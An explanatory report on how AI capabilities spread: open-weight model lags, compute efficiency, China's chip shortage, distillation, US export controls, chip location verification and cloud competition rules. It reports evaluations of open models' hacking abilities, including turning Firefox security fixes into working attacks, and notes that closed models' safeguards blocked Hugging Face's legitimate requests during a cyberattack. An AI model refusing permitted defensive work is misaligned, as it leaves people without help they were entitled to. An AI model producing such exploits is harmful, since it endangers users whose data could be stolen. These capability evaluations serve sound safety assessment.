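A country that keeps an old copy of a model has a substitute only while that copy is good enough for its needs, and the leading developers keep improving their models. The claim assumes that anyone a holder excludes cannot get a substitute in time, and that the holder's advantage lasts. Both assumptions depend partly on how far behind the followers are and whether the gap is growing.

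### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe training as two conversions:

compute = h(money spent)

performance = a(compute)

Here h is the amount of calculation a dollar buys, and a is algorithmic efficiency, the quality of model a developer gets from a given amount of calculation. Both improve over time.

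This has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach any given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets a better model for the same money. Those with the most compute therefore reach new capabilities first, and by the time others match them, the leaders have usually advanced further.

Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. A leader trains a new model in three months on 90,000 accelerators, a latecomer has only 10,000, and neither buys more. The table shows how many of today's accelerators each would need to do the same work with today's algorithms.

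| | Leader | Latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| After one year | 270,000 | 30,000 |
| After two years | 810,000 | 90,000 |

After two years the latecomer needs one ninth of the original compute, so it can match the leader's first model. But the leader's unchanged stock now does nine times as much. The latecomer stays two years behind for as long as these rates hold:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ latecomer's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

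With a ratio of 9 and a threefold gain, that is two years. With a ratio of 81 it is four.

The example assumes that nobody buys more chips, which favors the latecomer. In the longer version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. If the leader doubled its stock of chips every year, it would have 36 times the latecomer's compute after two years, and the latecomer would need another 3.3 years to match the model the leader trained at that point. Leading developers have also become more reluctant to publish their algorithms.

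### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the spread of AI by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

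Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month lag.

Both estimates may be too low, partly because closed developers keep some of their best models unreleased. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run open-weight models badly.

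The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used far fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, unlike well-defended real ones.

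AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

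In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes ran only a few tests and called the results preliminary. They also switched off the American models' filters, so the comparison reflects what the American developers have rather than what the public can use.

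The newest figures do not show a clear trend. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. But *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws.

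In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

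| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight model | 93 days |

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability if the newest closed model is a big improvement. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

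### Why are the lags so short?

Differences in compute alone would produce much longer lags. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a ratio of about 11. If efficiency triples each year, the formula gives a lag of more than two years. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be far too high to explain the difference between the predicted and observed lags.

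Latecomers can read published research, hire experienced staff and tune their models to public tests. They can also use distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens in total, would cost $100,000 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million tokens.

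How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. In late July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, and suggested sanctions or a ban on using Chinese models. This account comes from *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT that summarizes a study by the analyst firm RedMonk. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

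The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. This would make sense if public versions of American models refuse to write attack code, because a model trained on their outputs would then see few good examples. But a shortage of compute or expert training data could have the same effect.

Distillation also makes latecomers dependent on the leader. A developer can close suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, and outsiders can't distill a model the developer never releases. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. If they work, latecomers will have to discover more for themselves, and they will need chips to do so.

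### China's shortage of chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI identified the buildings with working cooling fans from satellite images, estimated the buildings' power capacity from their cooling equipment, and combined this with company statements and data on Huawei's chips.

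Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Colossus 1, which xAI rents to Anthropic, already has more than twice that. One site doesn't represent a whole country, but Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

By 2028, Huawei's output of computing power could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will then have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

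Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in other Asian countries. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has postponed releases because it has fewer chips to use.

### Free weights, expensive chips

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the best ones are too large for most users' machines. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8-Max model has 2.4 trillion weights, according to @IT. At one byte per weight, the weights alone take up 2,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 30 H100s and leave no room for input. A smaller version has 27 billion weights and fits on one H100.

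The imaginary hospital could buy one accelerator and run the small model for years. It would probably have to pay a host to run the large one, and the host could close the account, slow the service or install a compressed copy, much as the developer of a closed model could. The hospital would still be better off than before, because several hosts can offer the same weights and it could switch between them without testing a completely different model. But the hosts all need accelerators, and a government with authority over the hosts or their chip supplier could restrict them all at once.

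Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. A hospital that can accept a model about a year behind the best can therefore avoid depending on the owners of large data centres.

Equal access to weights also doesn't mean equal capacity. If two governments download the same model and one has seven times as many chips, that government can run about seven times as many AI workers. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that, in defence, the largest owners of compute can run more copies, or faster ones, even when others have equally good models.

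Developers may also stop publishing the weights of their best models. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has grown, and that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter than its licence for K2. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, kept its newer Muse Spark closed.

An open-weight model has already substituted for closed ones in an emergency. When Hugging Face was responding to a cyberattack, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so its staff used Z.ai's GLM instead.

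### When could a few months be decisive?

A developer that is six months ahead of every open-weight model may be only weeks ahead of its nearest rival with a closed model. The top position on Epoch AI's index has changed hands about every seven weeks. The lags above therefore measure the lead of a group of American companies, and of the government with authority over them, better than they measure the lead of any one company.

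The value of a few months' lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better program was hardly more useful. RedMonk judged that open-weight models had become good enough for practical work by July 2026 at the latest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) similarly finds that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

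A small lead matters more in direct contests such as chess, trading or a lawsuit, where the slightly better side can win most of the time. It also matters when a model crosses a threshold and gains a new ability. For example, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, and coming close does not give an attacker control of a machine.

A temporary lead could become permanent if being ahead helped the leader improve faster than its followers, for example by using its AI to speed up its research. So far there is little sign of this. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, and the top score on its index has risen in a roughly straight line.

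However, these measurements would miss a slow change. Suppose followers gain 14 points a year and an 8-point lead lets the leader improve 20% faster. After a year the gap would be 10.8 points, which is within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the current gap. If the leader improved twice as fast, the gap would grow to 22 points and be obvious, unless the leader kept its best models secret.

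A lead may last longer if the leader can block rivals, which governments have more power to do than developers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, withholding those chips could slow Chinese developers for years.

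Tom's Hardware suggests that the limits on renting chips and on distillation could increase the lag of Chinese models to nine months. Raschka's figure of 93 days, published a few weeks later, shows no such effect, but Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the new limits had much impact. Export controls also do not hold back other American developers.

A short lead could do lasting harm if an early action cannot be undone, and cyberattacks are the clearest case. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim only had to click once. Someone who had a model like this before browser makers were prepared could steal records that their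 owners could never make secret again.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a "critical period". If the leading developers help repair widely used software during this period, the repairs will still be in place when weaker models catch up. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence. For example, someone might use a weaker model to design a poison for which even a better model can't find an antidote.

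A lead of a few months could also do lasting harm without giving its holder lasting power. To make the lead permanent, the holder would have to use it to stop others from catching up, perhaps by disabling their data centres or taking control of their armed forces. The Firefox tests show that AI can produce attacks quickly and cheaply, but a country that loses its secrets to such an attack can still train its next model.

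## Does compute governance spread power or gather it?

Governments already withhold chips to slow their rivals. Some researchers want them to use the same power to make AI safer, by finding out who is training the most capable models and stopping those who break the rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument in detail. Several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

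They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI. Once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it, and nobody can call the copies back. Chips have four properties that make them easier to regulate:

1. Detectability. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, and satellite images usually show it.
2. Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at once.
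3. Quantifiability. A regulator can count chips and measure their speed.
4. Concentrated supply. A few companies dominate several of the steps in making them.

A regulator can use these properties to see who is building large models (visibility), steer chips towards some users and away from others (allocation), and stop or punish people who break the rules (enforcement). It could keep a register of AI chips, for example, or order a cloud company to close a developer's account.

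Sastry and colleagues want rules on training as well as on use, because a finished model is hard to track. A copy can run on a few chips, and a thief can take the weights abroad. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips, usually in a few large buildings. The rules could also exempt most computing, since data-centre AI chips were only about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

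The main instruments differ in how far they have become law:

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | In force; widened on November 19 | US Commerce Department |
| AI Diffusion rule | Never enforced; rescinded on November 19 | Nobody |
| Customer checks by data centres | Tied to the new export rule | Commerce, and the companies that do the checking |
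| Training-compute thresholds | In European and Californian law; revoked at US federal level | European Commission; California |
| Location verification | In a bill awaiting final votes in Congress | Commerce |
| International verification | Proposals | Whoever appoints the inspectors |

### Licences for chips, at home and abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues US export licences. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how BIS has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to limit Chinese companies' access to compute.

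The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have gone furthest. It set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and covered the weights of some models as well as chips. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed most of it on November 19, 2026, including the control on weights.

BIS replaced it on the same day with a rule about the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

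The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the limit is roughly 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750. If those chips do useful work 30% of the time, their speed is:

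750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 2.25 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that rate, a training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 would take about ten months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 14 years. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough compute without a licence to train a modest model, but not enough to keep up with the leaders. It could try renting just under the limit at several data centres, although BIS counts centres that share work as one.

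The rule gives BIS authority over what foreigners do with chips they already have. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need permission to start using installed chips for a restricted customer. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will judge applications case by case.

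BIS may not have this authority, because Commerce had earlier advised that remote use is not an export, and that advice also covered renting out computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's briefing, adds that BIS had lobbied for the House bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The government was also divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

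Congress may soon go further. In early December, its leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in chip exports. The original House version gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The Match Act would make US allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

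### Checking customers and counting operations

Cloud companies could check who their customers are before renting out thousands of chips, as banks must before opening accounts. Heim and colleagues proposed this in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They want cloud companies to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. A cloud company can often tell training from inference, and estimate how much compute a customer has used, without reading the customer's data. It already knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how they are connected.

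These checks would give cloud companies a new say in who can build AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that these companies have a reason to approve too many customers, because customers pay them. They would have the regulator decide and the cloud company carry out its decisions. This would leave the company less discretion, but the regulator would learn much more about who is developing AI.

The November rule relies on companies to check their customers. BIS expects a chip seller to keep records of how a foreign data centre examines its customers' ownership. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates stronger customer checks as moderately effective. These checks can reveal hidden owners before a sale, but cannot show what happens to the chips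 afterwards.

A training-compute threshold imposes extra duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so no university or start-up would have reached the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

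A compute threshold is easy to apply, but models trained at that threshold become more capable as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, then after three years a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The regulator can lower the threshold and cover more companies, or keep it and monitor only the newest models. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

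### How a signal can locate a chip

A chip seller may check a customer carefully and still not know where the chip goes next. Location verification is meant to solve this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation would not work well because smugglers can fake its signals and the real ones often don't get through a data centre's walls.

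The alternative is to time a reply. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent, and both travel through optical fibre at 200,000 kilometres a second, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler might have a faster radio link, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, which gives 1,500 kilometres. The chip is probably much closer, since real networks are slower.

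Suppose a company has a licence to use chips in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from one of the chips within 10 milliseconds. That chip cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The test also works badly near a border. To show that a chip in northern Vietnam had not moved 100 kilometres into China, a nearby server would need a reply in well under a millisecond.

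Several landmarks can narrow down a chip's location, but Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a smuggler who has the chip may be able to extract its key. Another machine near the landmark could then answer in its place. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip. The regulator can infer from the missing reply that something may be wrong, but not where the chip has gone.

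Experts disagree about how soon such a system could work. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective and think companies could introduce it in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years and describes its precision as relatively low, though that may be enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did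 not respond to the magazine.

The bill may not lead to signal checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable visit.

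Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, the men shipped the real servers, then showed inspectors dummies with copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Knowing where a chip is gives a government less power than being able to switch it off. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, cites a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. But *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports location checks, says regulators might later lock chips remotely if chips gain the right hardware. Congress could then remove the clause without having to build a new system.

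### Could countries verify a treaty?

The same tools could help countries check one another's promises, such as a promise to limit the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium. Both are hard to produce, and inspectors can track them from the factory to the place of use. The International Atomic Energy Agency has tracked nuclear material this way for decades.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a country might cheat on an AI treaty. It could build a secret chip factory, hide machines inside a declared one, or remove chips from a data centre or a shipment. Inspectors could compare a factory with its design plans to look for hidden rooms, and put cameras in declared data centres. They would also need to account for chips the country already owned.

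The comparison between chips and uranium has two serious weaknesses, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them in the same way. Plans for a bomb are also of little use without nuclear material, but someone who steals a model's weights already has the product of its training. Inspectors could count every large data centre and still miss a stolen model on a few machines.

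A more ambitious proposal would give several parties joint control of a training run. The chips would start only when every party had approved the run with a digital signature, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Sastry and colleagues consider this speculative and suitable only for extreme risks. They also point out that each party would hold a veto, which could give it "enormous power".

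### Does control protect the companies it relies on?

These instruments depend on concentrated supply. BIS can influence data centres in Malaysia because they need chips from Nvidia and a few other companies that it can regulate. If fifty companies in twenty countries made equally good accelerators, most of that influence would disappear. A government that relies on Nvidia for security therefore has a reason to hesitate before helping Nvidia's competitors, even if its own competition authority would like more of them.

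The November rule shows how export controls can favour companies that are already large. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. But it exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the US, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The five large American hyperscalers already owned most of the world's AI compute before the rule.

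Chip designers face a similar division. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that designers based in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify for one of the two statuses that let factories make and deliver their advanced chips without a licence. These designers face immediate disruption unless they already have the other status. BIS reasonably wants to stop companies from secretly ordering chips for Chinese customers, but the restriction may also protect Nvidia and AMD from some new competitors.

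Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these dangers, writing that compute governance can "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Companies might capture the regulator, officials might use records of computing to watch their critics, and hackers might take over a remote switch. Writing in early 2024, they saw no sign that cloud or chip companies were using their position for political ends. That was before the June 2026 directive, in which a government rather than a company cut off access.

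They propose five guardrails. Rules should exclude small-scale and ordinary computing, protect privacy, apply only to risks serious enough to justify preventive measures, be reviewed regularly, and include legal safeguards such as public comment and access to courts. The November rule meets some of these. It exempts small users and the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. But it took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards, so the affected companies had to comply before BIS had heard from them.

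### Do the controls leak, or create substitutes?

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about two fifths of the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 was smuggled. Critics can reasonably call this a large leak. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough.

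Defenders reply that controls don't have to be perfect. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive in smaller batches and come without the manufacturer's support. Even counting these chips, Chinese companies owned less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. Z.ai's postponed releases also suggest the shortage is real. However, Chinese open-weight models have trailed the leading American models by only a few months. There is stronger evidence that controls limit how much AI Chinese companies can run than that they keep China's best models far behind.

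The controls may also become less effective over time. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips gives the excluded country a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American technology. The United States would then lose the ability to monitor or restrict the supply chain. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in the China region in three months, and that ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. If Congress ends some of these sales, Chinese suppliers will have a larger home market.

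It is hard to say how much the controls have hastened China's replacement of foreign chips with its own. China was spending heavily on its chip industry by 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, so its progress since then cannot all be a response to them. Huawei's output is still only a small fraction of Nvidia's, which suggests that limits on chipmaking equipment and memory have slowed substitution even if limits on finished chips have encouraged it.

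If China succeeds in building its own chip supply chain, the world will have two instead of one. Many countries could then choose between them, which would weaken threats by Washington or Beijing to cut off supply. But a hospital that had built its systems around Chinese chips might be as dependent on Beijing as it had been on Washington.

### One government's licence or several?

The American system is close to a licensing regime run by one government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a licence after consulting other departments. It normally gives the applicant its reasons in a letter, as far as officials think secrecy allows, but does not give them to the public. The applicant can appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the general law on judicial review, so courts may hear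 claims that BIS violated the constitution or exceeded its powers, but will rarely consider whether a refusal was sensible.

As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block a licence that Commerce wants to approve, but not grant one that Commerce has refused. Either body could therefore stop a foreign data centre from getting a licence, and the data centre would have no new way to appeal.

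During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Any member could block another's request for an exception. Members could see one another's arguments, but they met in secret, and the companies and countries they excluded had no independent body to appeal to. Each member enforced the rules itself, and in the 1980s a Japanese company and a Norwegian one broke them by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

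How a group of governments votes matters as much as how many take part. Suppose each government wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests and wrongly approves 30% of dangerous ones, and makes these mistakes independently of the others.

| | One government | Five, each with a veto | Five, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 41% | 1% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 30% | 0.2% | 16% |

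If each government has a veto, the group stops almost every dangerous request but refuses four times as many harmless ones as a single government would. Majority voting reduces both errors compared with a single government. Real governments would do less well, because allies share intelligence and have the same rivals, and so tend to make the same mistakes. A government could also use its veto to withhold approval until the applicant's country gave it something unrelated in return.

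| | One government | Several, each with a veto | Several, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | That government | Any member | A majority |
| Who can see the reasons? | Its officials and, in part, the applicant | All members; others only if the rules say so | The same |
| Who can appeal? | The applicant, mostly to the same government | Nobody, unless members create an appeals panel | The same |

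A compute regime run by several governments makes it harder for one leader to act alone in punishing a company or country, because the others would have to review the case and agree. It doesn't necessarily help outsiders, since members could agree to keep them dependent. To prevent that, members would have to publish the reasons for their decisions, admit importing countries, and let an independent panel overturn refusals of access to compute.

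The countries that could start such a regime already control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, for example, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can restrict products that the United States cannot quickly replace. This gives Washington a reason to bargain with them. The Match Act would give them less say by requiring them to follow an American ban. Countries that make none of these products have little to bargain with, so they would get a vote only if the others chose to give them one.

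## What could limit the power of those who hold the levers?

Dominance requires all five premises to be true, so a remedy only has to make one of them false. The imaginary hospital would be reasonably safe, even with few chip makers in the world, if it could switch to another model overnight or if nobody could change its model without several other people agreeing.

### Fewer mergers, or separate companies

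Merger control lets a competition authority block a purchase, or attach conditions to it, before two companies combine. It applies mainly to compute. Authorities often first ask whether the two companies compete, but many AI deals join companies at different stages of the supply chain. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications for*, urges authorities to examine the whole chain, including reserved compute, access to models and the cost of switching. Nvidia and Hugging Face, for example, hardly compete, but Nvidia designs chips and Hugging Face distributes many of the models that run on them.

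Stricter merger control makes it harder for start-ups to raise money, because many investors hope to sell to a larger company. It also comes too late for much of the AI supply chain. TSMC won its market share mainly by building factories, so merger rules would not reduce it.

An authority could instead separate cloud companies from AI developers by making the cloud companies sell their shares in developers, as Sharma proposes, or even their own model businesses. A cloud company with no model to protect would have less reason to deny a developer compute or slow its requests, so separation would limit power over both compute and latency. But developers would lose an important source of money. Amazon and Google have invested about $41 billion in Anthropic. The three largest clouds would also remain just as large, and the hospital would have no more cloud companies to choose from.

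The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules of conduct for "gatekeepers", companies that many businesses need in order to reach their customers. In June 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure are gatekeepers, although neither meets the act's size thresholds. It pointed to high switching costs and found that AI tools had become a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. Together, the two services have 55% of the European market.

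Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* explains that under EU rules, gatekeepers may not favour their own products in certain ways and must let customers move their data and connect rival services. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Amazon objects that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers much of this, and Microsoft objects that the Commission has overlooked Google. According to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, the decision was still not final in early December, but unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect it within weeks.

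Britain has so far relied on persuasion. An official inquiry into the cloud market recommended investigating AWS and Azure under a new law that allows binding rules. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chose instead to work with the two companies on voluntary steps, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes. The CMA reported that by October the companies had begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, and had abolished data transfer fees for customers who leave. It wants further changes and plans another update in spring 2027.

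The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, has proposed special powers over Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and the AI assistant Copilot, with a final decision due by February 13, 2027. Macfarlanes notes that these powers would let the CMA act on the licence terms for running Microsoft's software on rival clouds. The CMA has not ruled out binding rules on Microsoft's cloud business and says it may still open a full investigation. According to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*, Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that the company's position in cloud does not justify such rules.

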